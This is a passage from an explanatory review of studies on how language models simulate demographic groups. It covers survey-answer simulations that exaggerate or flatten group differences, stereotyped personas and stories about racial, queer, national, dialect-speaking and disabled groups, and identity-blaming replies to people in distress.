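It is about 12% when the correlation is 0.1 and 51% when it is 0.5. The simulated respondents showed substantially more constraint than real people. When Barrie and Cerina held the personas' demographic traits constant, constraint fell much further for the models than for people, so demographics accounted for more of the models' constraint than of people's.

The models also lacked weaker patterns that cut across the main one. For example, a real survey might contain many people who want both higher taxes on the rich and stricter abortion laws, while a simulated one might have hardly any. A campaign looking for voters with mixed views would have trouble finding them in the simulation.

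### Differences that shrink

Wang, Shan and Ku used survey answers from 1,000 members of Pew's panel, who were asked about economic inequality in 2019, and from 1,513 Americans, who were asked about national identity in 2023. They gave each model 15 facts about a person, such as age, income, race and religion, and eight of that person's answers to other questions. They then calculated how likely the model was to give each answer to a new question.

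The analysis covered about 2,550 comparisons in which two groups' real answers differed by at least five percentage points. In the median open model, the typical simulated gap was only 21% of the real one.

Even a good forecaster would fall somewhat short of 100% on this test, because some of the large gaps in the survey were large by chance. To see how much of the gap could be predicted from the same information, the team fitted an ordinary statistical model to other respondents' answers. It recovered 74% of the typical gap in the Pew data and 55% in the survey on national identity, so the language models missed much of what could be predicted from the data.

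Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to think that the government need not prioritise cutting economic inequality, but seven of the 11 open models put the two groups within five points of each other. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but in seven models atheists were more likely to say so. About one in nine of the clear differences that the models produced went in the wrong direction. The share was about a quarter for religion in the Pew data and almost half for ethnic origin in the survey on national identity.

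The median model reproduced 76% of the group differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes. The statistical model reproduced 92% and 77% respectively. Income makes it fairly easy to guess whether someone owns shares, while religion is a much less obvious guide to their views on pensions. The researchers split the questions into these two types after noticing the pattern in comparisons by race, so the result for race is not an independent test.

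### A new identity with nearly the same answers

Robbani described people to Mistral 7B by two traits, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18–29 and Democrat. The real answers for 169 such combinations came from Pew surveys. Robbani then replaced one identity with another and measured how much closer the model's prediction came to the new group's real answers. The improvement averaged about 0.004, or roughly 1% of the total error of about 0.37. In a version of Mistral further trained to follow instructions, the improvement was 3.9% of the total error.

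This measure counts movement only if it brings the model's answer closer to the group's real average. Suppose the average answer of group *B* is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model answers 0.3 as a member of group *A* and 0.9 as a member of group *B*. Both answers are 0.3 away from the real average, so the measure records no movement, although the answer moved by 0.6. A low score could therefore come from a model that ignores identity or from one that stereotypes heavily.

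Mistral probably did ignore it. On one question, Americans aged 18–29 and 50–64 differed by 11 points, but the model's answers for them differed by only 1.7. The effect also varied with the traits. It was 0.019 for education with income and 0.017 for age with party, but only about 0.003 for race with religion and 0.002 for religion with party. Robbani did find places inside the model where groups were arranged in roughly the same pattern as their real opinions, with correlations of up to 0.63, but the model made little use of this information in its answers.

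Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, found similar rigidity in GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 and Qwen3. They gave the models profiles of 100 real people from the WVS, with 16 questions on gender, politics and religion. One man, born in the 1970s with a middle level of education, agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl, but the simulated version of him strongly disagreed. When the team asked the models what people with particular traits might argue, the arguments on half of the questions all took the same side, whatever the traits were.

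Yu and colleagues did not calculate gaps between groups, so their results show that the models were inflexible without showing how much the models understated real differences. But Chen and colleagues, who used the same survey, formed nearly the opposite impression.

### Explaining the disagreement

Because greater uniformity within groups is enough to raise the variance share, the July and November results could both be right. One is mainly about variance shares and the other about gaps. But this explanation works badly for questions with few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question with two equally large groups, a variance share of *v* requires

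$$\text{gap} \geq \frac{2v}{1+v}$$

A share of 10% needs a gap of at least 18 points, and a share of 67% needs at least 80. Two uniform groups, in which nearly all members give the same answer, must either agree or disagree almost completely. The question about banks has three possible answers and compares seven political categories, so the figures differ, but a share of 67% still implies large gaps. Chen and colleagues also measured gaps directly and found that those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 were typically more than twice the real size. The two teams therefore disagree about the gaps themselves.

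The choice of comparisons explains more. Wang, Shan and Ku examined only differences that real people clearly show, so they could not count differences that a model invents. Suppose real people in two groups differ by 20 points on each of two questions and by 2 points on each of two others, while a model gives gaps of 4 points on each of the first two and 30 on each of the others. Their method would use only the first two questions and conclude that the model shrinks differences to a fifth of their size. Over all four questions, however, the model's average gap is 17 points and the real one is 11.

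The July data contain such invented differences. One WVS question asks whether the government or individuals should be responsible for ensuring that everyone is provided for. Real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than five points, while simulated respondents differed by 74. A model can shrink most real group differences and still make identity look far too important overall if it adds large differences where real ones are small. This is the most plausible way to reconcile the two results, but it remains an inference until someone applies both methods to the same answers.

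Political identity accounts for part of the disagreement too. The July profiles for the GSS included party and political views, and political views produced the most extreme results. The November profiles left politics out, and their worst results were for religion and ethnic origin. Text about politics often describes what conservatives and liberals believe, which may lead models to associate "conservative" with particular opinions much more strongly than "Catholic". But the WVS profiles also left politics out, and they showed at least as much exaggeration. Robbani's results for religion with party also show that naming a party does not always change a model's answers much.

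Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) did not find the contrast between politics and religion in *SimBench*, which tested how well 45 models could predict groups' answers. The models were weakest on both religious and ideological groups. The score measures how far the predictions are from the real answers, so it doesn't show whether the models exaggerated these groups' views or toned them down. Smith found that Pew's digital twins were especially error-prone for both a political group, Republicans, and a racial one, Black adults.

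The November study provides evidence that longer descriptions do not shrink group differences by diluting each label. Seven of its models reproduced 40% of the real differences in the Pew data when the prompt included none of a person's earlier answers, and 42% when it included eight. Cutting the record from 15 facts to four lowered the figures for the remaining traits by at most 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also paired each person's eight answers with 15 facts about another person chosen at random. The models reproduced 36% of the Pew differences when the results were grouped by the facts in the prompt, but only 12% when they were grouped by the actual traits of the people who gave the answers. The models' group differences therefore came mostly from the labels, even with a person's real answers in the same prompt. Peng and colleagues found much the same with hundreds of answers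 per person.

Pew's twins also had both a profile and earlier answers, yet Smith found that they tended to exaggerate differences. Unlike Wang, Shan and Ku, Pew recorded one answer per simulated person. If a model always gives its most likely answer, this can make each group look unanimous and widen the gap between groups. For example, if the chance of saying yes is 55% in one group and 45% in another, the model will record yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second, turning a 10-point difference into a 100-point one. Chat models can behave much like this. When Chen and colleagues repeated a GSS prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed only about 1% of its answers.

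However, asking for probabilities did not reliably solve the problem. On the WVS, it cut Llama 3.3 70B's median excess from 14 points to 5 but left Claude Sonnet 4.6's at about 10. How researchers obtain the probabilities may also matter. Hu and colleagues found that for chat models, written-out probabilities match people's answers much better than probabilities calculated from the likelihood of the next word. The November study calculated its open models' probabilities from the likelihood of each complete answer, which may have made those models look worse than written-out percentages would have. But Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote out percentages, and its typical gap was still only about a fifth of the real one.

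### The same prompt in different models

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. In the July study, its typical gap between groups was at least 1.3 times the real gap on the GSS and at least twice the real gap on the WVS. In the November study, its typical gap was 27% of the real gap in the Pew data and 6% in the survey on national identity. The same model exaggerated group differences in one study and understated them in the other, so the choice of models can't explain the whole conflict.

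Results still vary widely between models within each study. In the Pew data, the typical simulated gap ranged from 1% of the real one for Qwen2.5 7B to 85% for Gemma 4 31B, with GPT-6.1 Terra at 64%. The headline figure of a fifth therefore understates how much of the gap the best models reproduce, although Gemma 4 31B still missed 38% of the real differences. A later version of Mistral 7B reproduced only 4% of the gap, which suggests that the rigidity Robbani found is typical of that model but much less typical of stronger ones.

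Larger models were usually better in November, but not in July, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Haiku 4.5. Both results can be right, because a model that responds more strongly to the labels in its prompt will reproduce more real differences and may also produce more false ones.

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, found that some models exaggerated gender differences while others erased them. They had several models rate, as a man and as a woman, how harmful 160 claims might be to particular groups. Some claims were trivial, such as "A circle is round", and nobody should consider them harmful. All three versions of GPT-3.5 still rated these claims differently as a man than as a woman, by 0.20 to 0.38 points on average, and so did Amazon's Titan, by 0.19.

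In ratings the researchers collected from a small sample of real people, women were more concerned than men about claims on abortion. GPT-4 and Llama 3 each understated this difference by 0.89 points. Titan, which had produced a spurious gender difference for claims about circles, understated this real one by 0.65. The error also changed between versions of GPT-3.5. The June 2023 version overstated the difference by 1.14 points, and the November version by only 0.10, which could easily be chance.

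Neumann and colleagues also proposed a test that needs no human answers. They asked models for an average or neutral rating, which should fall between the ratings for men and for women. In 80% of the 64 combinations of model, prompt and topic, it was more extreme than both. At least one of the three ratings must then be wrong, although the test does not show which. A team could run this check in an afternoon before paying for a survey. Passing it would not prove much, because a model that gave everyone the same rating would also pass.

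### Choosing a segment

Companies often want to know which group to aim a product or message at. Chen and colleagues imitated this decision with the July data. For each question and trait, they found the group, or "segment", with the largest share of answers at the high end of the scale. They also calculated the gap between the largest and smallest segment shares. Then they compared the model's results with those of the full survey.

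The models typically inflated the gap about two- to fourfold, although the medians for individual models ranged from 1.3 to 4.7. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with single answers:

- the median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the GSS and 2.5 times on the WVS
- the model picked the wrong segment in 50% of GSS cases and 72% of WVS cases
- in 28% of WVS cases, it showed a gap of at least 25 points where real people differed by 10 or less.

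The last figure rose to 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers argue that such errors are worse than random noise because they all push a company toward dividing its customers into too many segments.

The model picked the wrong segment half of the time on the GSS, but its choices did contain some information, because most traits have more than two segments. A random guess among five would be wrong 80% of the time. The count also doesn't reflect how large each error was. If 50% of one segment and 49% of another support a product, picking the wrong one lowers support by only one percentage point.

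The small samples also make the models look worse than they are. If five segments each had 20 simulated people, and every person were equally likely to land on either end of the scale, the highest and lowest segments would differ by about 26 points on average by chance. That is enough to count as an invented split. Small polls of real people have a similar problem. If support is 50% in one segment and 55% in another, a poll of 50 people from each would put the wrong segment ahead about 30% of the time. A fairer test would compare the model with a poll of 100 real people, as well as with the full survey. Chance cannot plausibly explain the largest errors, such as the 74-point gap between levels of education.

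The November results suggest the opposite risk. For about three in ten of the real differences, a researcher using the models' answers would conclude that the two groups differ by less than five points. A company relying on those answers could miss a segment that thinks differently.

### The missing human outsiders

All seven of these teams compared their models with group members' own answers, and Chen and colleagues, Robbani, and Wang, Shan and Ku also compared theirs with statistical forecasts. None asked people outside a group to predict its members' answers, so these comparisons can show that a model is wrong about a group, but not whether it is more wrong than a human outsider would be. They also cannot test for misportrayal, because they include no imitations of members by outsiders.

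Without simulated respondents, a marketing team that has no survey data would rely on its own guesses, which may be no more accurate. In the study by Graham and colleagues, people put the moral difference between liberals and conservatives at about two and a half times its real size, close to the typical exaggeration for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The questions and measures were too different to conclude that people and the model are equally accurate, but the comparison shows that a twofold exaggeration is not obviously worse than human judgement.

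The statistical forecasts cannot substitute for human estimates, because they are based on thousands of real answers that an outsider has never seen. Researchers could make a proper comparison by asking a few hundred people to estimate how each group answered the same GSS or Pew questions, then scoring those estimates in the same way as the models'.

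## Minority groups in generated stories, personas and replies

Generated stories, chatbot characters and advice reach a much larger public than simulated survey answers, which mostly go to researchers and their clients. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports that creative writing, including stories, role play and simulated interviews, made up 21% of interactions in a 2024 audit of language model use, more than any other category. The US Department of Homeland Security has tested a system in which immigration officers practise interviewing refugees played by a model.

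Because a story has no average or standard deviation to check against a survey, researchers look at the words, topics and roles that a model gives each group. Ideally, they compare these with what members of the group write themselves.

### Early comparisons with human writing

In one of the first studies of this kind, *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal*, Kambhatla, Stewart and Mihalcea (2022) asked Black and White crowdworkers to answer the same prompts twice, once as themselves and once as a person of another race. Some of the features that best distinguished the imitations from the self-portrayals were well-known stereotypes, and White participants seemed to use these more than Black participants did.

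Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, gave similar prompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The models wrote 2,700 personas, or short portraits of imaginary people, for 15 combinations of race and gender. The researchers counted words from published lists of Black and White stereotypes in the personas of those races and in the texts that Kambhatla's team had collected. The models used these words more often than people did.

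However, the models used only the listed words that sounded neutral or flattering, such as "tall" and "athletic", while people used a broader range. The models' personas never contained "poor", "violent", "criminal" or "lazy".

Word lists are a crude test, because a word like "tall" may simply describe the person. They also gave an odd result for GPT-3.5, whose White personas contained more words from the list for Black people than its Black personas did. Cheng and colleagues therefore also looked for any words that were unusually common in one group's personas compared with those of White people and men. In GPT-4's personas, these words included "petite" for Asian women and "strength" and "resilience" for Black women.

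Both models are long out of date, so the size of the difference is a poor guide to current models. But later researchers kept the main idea, that a text can stereotype a group while praising it.

### Race in 1,512 generated personas

Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, asked 126 Americans of various races six questions about themselves, including their values, their hopes and their average day. They then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer the same questions in each participant's place. Each model received four kinds of prompt, ranging from one that gave only the participant's race to one that also gave age, sex, occupation, birthplace and relationship status. This produced 12 personas per participant, or 1,512 in all.

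People of every race wrote mostly about ordinary life, using words such as "work", "people", "time" and "family". The personas focused much more on race and culture. Words that distinguished the Hispanic personas from the White ones included "abuela" (grandmother), "salsa" and "roots", and those that distinguished the Black personas included "resilience", "justice", "jazz" and "Atlanta". Words that distinguished real Black participants from White ones included "analytical", "tech" and "friendly".

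A preprint of the study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues shows several generated and human answers side by side. In one generated answer, a Black engineer names resilience as a defining trait and recalls often being "the only woman and person of color in the room". The human answer beside it comes from a single parent of five who volunteers as a patient advocate and spends a lot of time at the doctor's because of a weak immune system. This person's life also sounds hard, but for reasons with no obvious connection to race.

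The next table shows how varied the answers were when the prompt gave only a race. The measure is based on the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers. The published values seem to be doubled, because such an average can't be much above 1.

| Group | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 |
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 |
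| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 |

The models' answers were 12% less varied than people's for the White group and between 26% and 42% less varied for the other four. Lee and colleagues had found that ChatGPT's texts about minorities were more alike than its texts about White Americans, but they had no human texts to show whether this reflected a real difference. In this study, people's answers were about equally varied in all five groups, so the differences in the models' answers did not reflect real ones. Fuller profiles made the models' answers more varied overall, but still less varied than people's.

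The study also gives each group a "novelty" score, which was 0.334 for Native American personas and only 0.060 for White ones. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues read this as a sign that the models make racial groups too different from one another. But the score is twice the gap between a group's own variety and the variety of the whole collection:

$$\text{novelty} = 2 \times |d_{\text{group}} - d_{\text{all}}|$$

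A group gets a high score if its members all write much the same thing, even if other groups write it too, so the score adds little to the finding about variety. Vocabulary is better evidence that the models exaggerate differences between groups.

The vocabulary evidence also has a weakness, because every prompt gave the model a race, while the questions to participants did not mention race. People who had just read "You are a Black woman" might also write more about being Black. But this can't easily explain the whole result, because race still stood out most in the full profiles, which also named an occupation and a relationship status. Researchers could test the effect of mentioning race by reminding half the participants of their race before they write.

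### Queer characters in everyday conversations

Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025), in *Unequal Voices*, tested whether models confine queer characters to a few topics, even when sexuality and gender need not come up. The characters talked to a landlord, doctor, friend or manager, or a professor wrote a letter of recommendation for them. In one prompt, a friend asks about holiday plans. When Gemma 3 played a "cis man" (one who is not transgender), the character described a small gathering with his ageing parents. When it played a gay man, the character complained about his family and about an aunt who had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend".

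The researchers used 20 queer identities, three plain ones ("man", "woman" and "person") and nine explicitly non-queer ones, such as "straight woman". The non-queer identities are a control for whether models talk about any identity that a prompt names. If they did, straight characters would keep bringing up being straight. Four open models each wrote 18,600 texts for each of the five settings. A later revision of the study includes Qwen3.5, a model from 2026.

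Software sorted the texts by topic. To compare two groups, the researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *P*<sub>t</sub> and *Q*<sub>t</sub> are the shares of each group's texts on topic *t*, and *M*<sub>t</sub> is the average of the two, then

$$\text{divergence} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t P_t \log_2 \frac{P_t}{M_t} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_t Q_t \log_2 \frac{Q_t}{M_t}$$

The divergence is 0 if the groups have the same mix of topics and 1 if they have no topic in common. Suppose the only topics are identity and work, and identity is the topic of 40% of the texts about queer characters and 5% of the other texts. The divergence is then 0.14. It would also be 0.14 if the first topic were cooking instead of identity, so it doesn't distinguish stereotypes from other differences in topic.

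In every model and setting, the topics for queer characters differed from those for both other sets. From the topics and characteristic words, the researchers found that queer characters talked more about pronouns, discrimination and conflict over their identity, while the other characters talked about whatever suited the setting. Conversations between queer patients and doctors turned unusually often to sexual health or gender transition. Some doctors ask real transgender patients about their gender when they come in with an unrelated problem, which patients call "trans broken arm syndrome". The letters of recommendation, though, were much more alike across the three sets.

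LGBTQ+ raters then read 204 texts from each of two models, with the identity words removed, and guessed whether each character was queer. Ghosal and colleagues estimate that 38% of Gemma's queer texts and 74% of Llama 3.3 70B's contained a clear signal. Their estimates imply the following rates at which a rater judged a character to be queer:

| Model | Queer characters | Other characters |
|---|---|---|
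| Gemma 3 27B | 69% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 29% |

The researchers counted a mid-scale rating as "queer", which raises all four figures. The gap between the columns is more informative than the figures themselves, and it is much larger for Llama.

The study did not collect answers from queer people for comparison. Some of them would surely mention a partner or a difficult relative when asked about the holidays, perhaps more often than straight people would mention their own sexuality. The study therefore shows that the models treat the groups differently, but not that they exaggerate the real difference between them. Ghosal and colleagues propose that queer characters should have the same range of topics as anyone else, except where people's experiences have been documented to differ. Applying this rule would require the missing human answers.

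### Characters from other countries

Models can also stereotype characters through the roles they give them. Nguyen and colleagues searched 500,000 very short stories about Americans for characters with a foreign nationality or background. Five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, wrote the stories. Half of the prompts put one character in a stronger position than the other, as in "an American star student who mentors a struggling student". Foreign characters in the resulting stories had the weaker position 8,919 times and the stronger one 145 times.

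This ratio is misleading because the prompt had already made the stronger character American. A model could give that character a foreign background only by adding a detail such as an Italian grandmother. Italy accounted for 42% of the foreign backgrounds in the stronger role, nearly all in stories about teaching someone to cook Italian food.

The researchers saw that naming a country might favour it, so they had GPT-4.1 Nano write another 292,500 stories in which the stronger character came from each of 195 countries in turn. Only 172 stories included a character of another nationality. That character was always in the weaker role, because every prompt again specified where the stronger character came from. Prompts about the United States produced 21 of the 172, more than prompts about any other country. Leaving both characters' nationalities open would better test whether models portray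 foreigners as weak.

The kinds of weaker role are more informative, because the restriction applied equally to every foreign nationality. The researchers grouped countries whose characters appeared in similar roles in the first set of stories:

| Countries | Most common role | Share of appearances | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee mentored by a software developer | 59% | 2.75 bits |
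| Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya, Nigeria and four others | Patient treated by a doctor | 58% | 2.90 bits |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | Patient treated by a nurse | 51% | 2.97 bits |
| France, Italy, Japan, Brazil and ten others | Friend learning a new skill | 20% | 4.27 bits |
| Mexico, China, Thailand and four others | Pupil struggling in a foreign-language class | 18% | 4.66 bits |

Entropy measures variety. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common roles that would be just as varied, which is about 7 for the group that includes India and 19 for the group that includes France. These figures describe flattening, but they aren't compared with stories written by people. People are unlikely to give more than half of all characters from four large countries the same job, though they might also write many stories about Indian programmers.

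The last group has the most varied roles but also some of the clearest stereotypes. When prompted for a story with a pupil who was struggling with a foreign language, Claude 2 wrote about a boy named Juan who has just moved from Mexico and is struggling in Spanish class until the star student, Sara, offers to help. The model apparently linked struggling with a foreign language to being Mexican so strongly that it ignored which language the class was learning.

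### African-American English

Models can also exaggerate group differences when they imitate how a group speaks. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, studied a dialect with its own grammatical rules, in which "he be working" means he usually works. They compared interviews with 272 native speakers to 1,000 interviews from each of three models. The table shows how many sentences per 10,000 contain each feature of the dialect.

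| Feature | Example | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual *be* | "He be doing too much" | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Multiple negatives | "I don't never have no problems" | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| *Ain't* | "I ain't doing all that" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 1 |

All three models used most of the dialect's features, including multiple negatives, less often than real speakers do. Gemma and Llama used "ain't" two to three times as often as real speakers, but GPT-4o mini hardly used it in interviews. Overall, the generated dialect was less distinctive than the real one, with one or two features overdone. The choice of which features to count can therefore determine whether a study finds that a model caricatures Black speakers or makes them sound too much like everyone else.

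The content of the interviews looks more stereotyped than their grammar. Dunlap and McCoy read ten generated interviews from each model and often found poverty, gangs and absent fathers, with basketball or the army as a way out. The stories repeated one another and usually had an uplifting message about family or giving back to the community.

It is unclear whether the models exaggerated these difficulties, because the researchers did not count how often the real interviewees described poverty or violence. They were born between 1890 and 2005, so many of the older ones would have lived under legal segregation and may have described much worse. The prompt may also have encouraged drama by asking for a life story of at least 4,000 words. When the models wrote tweets instead, the topics were mostly unremarkable.

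### Portrayals that are too positive

Words such as "resilience" can make a group's life sound both harder and more admirable than its members do. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this "benevolent bias". They found that the personas had a more positive tone than people's own answers in every racial group, especially for Hispanic personas, which averaged 0.81 on a scale from –1 to 1, compared with 0.48 for Hispanic participants. Drawing on psychological research on positive stereotypes, they argue that admiration can still confine people to a fixed role. For example, a Black woman may find it harder to ask for help if everyone expects her to be strong.

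However, a text with a positive tone can still describe serious hardship. For example, "I am proud of how my family overcame poverty" would score as positive. Tone scores therefore can't replace the difficulty ratings in the study of 16 identities, and none of the studies of stories and personas asked readers how hard the characters' lives seemed.

When models write as disabled people, their cheerful tone seems to hide hardship. For *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) collected 1,250 posts by disabled people from six Reddit forums, one on disability in general and the others on blindness, deafness, autism, cerebral palsy and depression. They had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral write 1,080 social media posts as people with these conditions.

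At least 96% of each model's posts were positive in tone, while 53% of the Reddit posts were negative. An automatic classifier found signs of moderate or severe depression in 47% of the Reddit posts but in none of GPT-4o mini's, even when the model was playing someone with depression. The models used words such as "grateful", "proud", "inclusion" and "journey" more often, while disabled people wrote more about pain, doctors, jobs and money.

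Disability activists have long criticised stories that present disabled people mainly as an inspiration to others. These stories can hide practical problems. A charity that relied on the generated posts might conclude that its clients want encouragement, when many of them are worried about losing their income.

Reddit is an uncertain benchmark, though. People often turn to a forum when something has gone wrong, and anonymity lets them say things they would not tell their friends. The models were asked to write introductions for an unnamed social network, where even unhappy people may hide how they feel. This matters especially for disability, because outsiders tend to overestimate unhappiness, as they did for the dialysis patients in the study by Riis and colleagues. Generated posts that matched Reddit exactly might have made disabled people's lives look too bleak.

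The models also write cheerfully about people in general, as the racial personas show. Measuring how much of the idealisation is specific to disability therefore requires comparing generated posts by disabled people with posts generated from prompts that mention no disability. Bombieri and colleagues made this comparison and report that career and entertainment came up more often for people without a stated disability. Omitting such topics can stereotype disabled people as much as describing them as brave.

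### Replies to people in distress

A model that replies to a real person can check its assumptions against what that person has said, and the audit *CompAIssionate Other* tested whether six models do this. The researchers took social media posts by people in distress, most of whom had expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and excluded posts that mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexuality or similar traits. They added one sentence to the start of each post, such as "I'm Black" or "I'm straight", and left the rest unchanged, so any consistent difference between the replies must come from that sentence.

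The identity made little difference to whether a model recognised the danger or gave details of a crisis service, but it affected how some models explained the distress. The table shows how often two of the six models suggested that the identity was a cause when the writer had not said so.

| Model and set of posts | Marginalised identity | Majority identity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Reddit | 4.6% | 0.5% |
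| Gemini 3.8 Flash, self-harm posts | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, Reddit | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, self-harm posts | 8.9% | 0.2% |

Three other models did the same less often, and Phi-4-mini almost never did. The rates varied widely between groups. Replies to immigrants were the most likely to treat the writer's identity as the problem and among the least likely to offer help with it. Gemini blamed immigration in 14% of its replies to immigrants in the Reddit set and 34% in the self-harm set. Fewer than 3% of all replies to immigrants suggested a service for immigrants, while 15% to 28% of replies to LGBTQ+ writers suggested an LGBTQ+ service.

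GPT-5 nano labelled whether each reply blamed an identity. One of the researchers checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 49, which is reassuring, although the wording of a sympathetic reply can be ambiguous.

People usually mention a fact because they think it matters, so a human volunteer might also assume that a message beginning "I'm an immigrant" is partly about immigration. The audit had no human replies for comparison, so it can't show that models make this assumption more often than people do. But relevance alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the models seldom blamed being White, straight, a student or a teacher when a message began that way. A longer prompt, developed with a clinician, also brought the overall rate below 1%, though the models then generally mentioned identity less.

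### Mentioning discrimination without reducing people to it

A model that never mentioned discrimination would also misrepresent minorities, because many of their members face it. Two easy checks on a reply distinguish an accurate mention from one that reduces the person to discrimination. The first is whether the person said they had faced it, or the model at least presents it as a possibility. The second is whether the reply still includes the rest of what the person said.

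The reply in which "your immigration status" replaced "financial worries" fails both checks. The writer was recovering from surgery and worried about rent and a relationship. The only reference to immigration in the message was the added sentence "I'm an immigrant". The reply still mentioned the surgery and the relationship, but not the rent.

The model could instead have kept the mention of rent and added one sentence asking whether being an immigrant made it harder to get help with money. That would raise a difficulty that some immigrants have without assuming that this one does. Suppose immigration status contributes to the distress of 30% of immigrants who write such messages. A model that always attributes the distress to immigration status will be wrong 70% of the time, even though immigrants as a group do have this problem.

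These checks don't work for fiction, because an invented character hasn't said anything that the model could ignore. Suppose family conflict, such as an aunt refusing to accept her nephew's boyfriend, appears in 20% of the holiday stories that gay men tell about themselves and in 60% of those a model writes about gay men. Each generated story might be realistic, but together they would make family conflict look three times as common as it is. Similarly, a cheerful post by a blind person is misleading only when nearly all such posts are cheerful. A reader therefore often can't tell from a single text whether a model is reducing a group to one experience.

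Even members of a group may disagree about a single text. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 users of AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. The participants talked to a chatbot that could take on different races and genders. Some wanted a companion who shared their background, while others hoped for an outside perspective. Some disliked obvious signs of race but still expected culturally distinctive answers. Participants also disagreed about which portrayals were meaningful and which were stereotypes, so no single portrayal could have satisfied all of them.

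### Effects on readers

Much of the worry about stereotyped text is that readers will come to believe it, but none of these studies of generated text tested whether they do. The studies measured the text itself, or asked people to identify or discuss the characters, but did not compare readers' beliefs about a group before and after reading.

Some evidence makes it plausible. In the experiment by Kashima and Kashima, people who learned what four members of a fictional group had in common came to see them as more alike. Repeated stories about Indian programmers could work the same way. Democrats also changed their estimates of Republicans' views after ten minutes with a chatbot, though that study had no control group. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024), which includes research on fashion magazine covers, reports that more inclusive content lowers bias. One of its surveys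 asked participants what percentage of Americans associate "fashionable" and "classy" with White people and with Black people. This measures what participants think others believe, which may differ from what they believe themselves. Magazine covers are also quite different from stories or a chatbot's advice.

Readers can also reject what they read. In 2023 Meta introduced a chatbot character called Liv, a "proud Black queer momma of two" who wrote about collard greens and fried chicken. When Liv's profile spread widely in 2025, critics called the character a caricature of Black culture, and Meta removed it. Subtler portrayals may be harder to notice. In tests by Wang, Shi and their team, three models gave more submissive answers to a psychological questionnaire when playing Asian men than when playing White men. A user who talks to only one such companion cannot make that comparison.

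An inaccurate text does not necessarily make its readers less accurate on average, because the direction of any effect also depends on what they already believed. An overly cheerful account of blindness could improve the judgement of sighted people who expect blindness to be miserable, as long as it doesn't move them too far past the truth. The same account could make a reader with accurate beliefs less willing to support disability benefits.

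An experiment could randomly assign readers to stories about a group written by its members, by outsiders or by a model, or to stories about something else. A week later, the readers would estimate how varied the group's members are, how much they differ from other people and how hard they find their lives. The researchers could then compare these estimates with members' own answers. Including stories by human outsiders is important because readers have always encountered many of them. If those stories distort beliefs as much as the model's stories do, the main danger from models may be the amount of text they produce.

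## What causes the exaggeration and what reduces it

Wang and colleagues trace the models' errors to training text that mixes insiders' and outsiders' writing without labels, and to training that rewards a model for predicting likely text, which may push it toward the most typical answer. Other researchers blame the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, the wording of prompts, or a tendency to generalise from a few cases. Each explanation implies a change that should reduce the errors, and researchers have now tried most of these changes.

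### Names instead of labels

If outsiders' texts cause misportrayal, a typical name should work better than a label, because it points the model toward insiders' writing. An article signed "Darnell Pierre" was probably written by a Black man, while anybody could have written a text containing the words "Black man". Wang and colleagues tried two names each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, telling the models to speak exactly as Darnell Pierre, Imani Pierre, Connor Miller and so on would.

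The names often moved the Black personas' answers about politics and life in America away from outsiders' imitations and partway toward insiders' own answers, with exceptions such as Black men on Llama 2. The names had less effect for White men and women.

This last result doesn't fit the theory well. If "White person" leads a model to draw on texts written by outsiders, as Wang and colleagues suspect, a name like Connor Miller should have helped at least as much as Darnell Pierre did. It didn't, possibly because Connor Miller suggests no particular race to the model, which then answers as an American in general.

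The improvement for Black personas has other possible explanations. A name may lead the model to write less about race, which would make its answers less like outsiders' imitations even if it drew on no Black author. The researchers also changed the instruction along with the label. Their usual prompt began "Speak from the perspective of", while the prompt with names told the model who it was and to speak exactly like that person. In a separate check with the label "Black woman", a similar change of wording alone shifted GPT-3.5's answers.

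Names don't help some of the groups that most need help, because no name indicates that someone is non-binary or has impaired vision. The models consistently misportrayed both groups.

### More randomness

The usual way to get more varied text from a model is to raise its temperature. A model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and gives each candidate *i* a probability *p*<sub>i</sub>. At temperature *T*, it picks candidate *i* with probability

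$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are, and a higher one brings them closer together. If two words have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 1.4 changes these to 83% and 17%.

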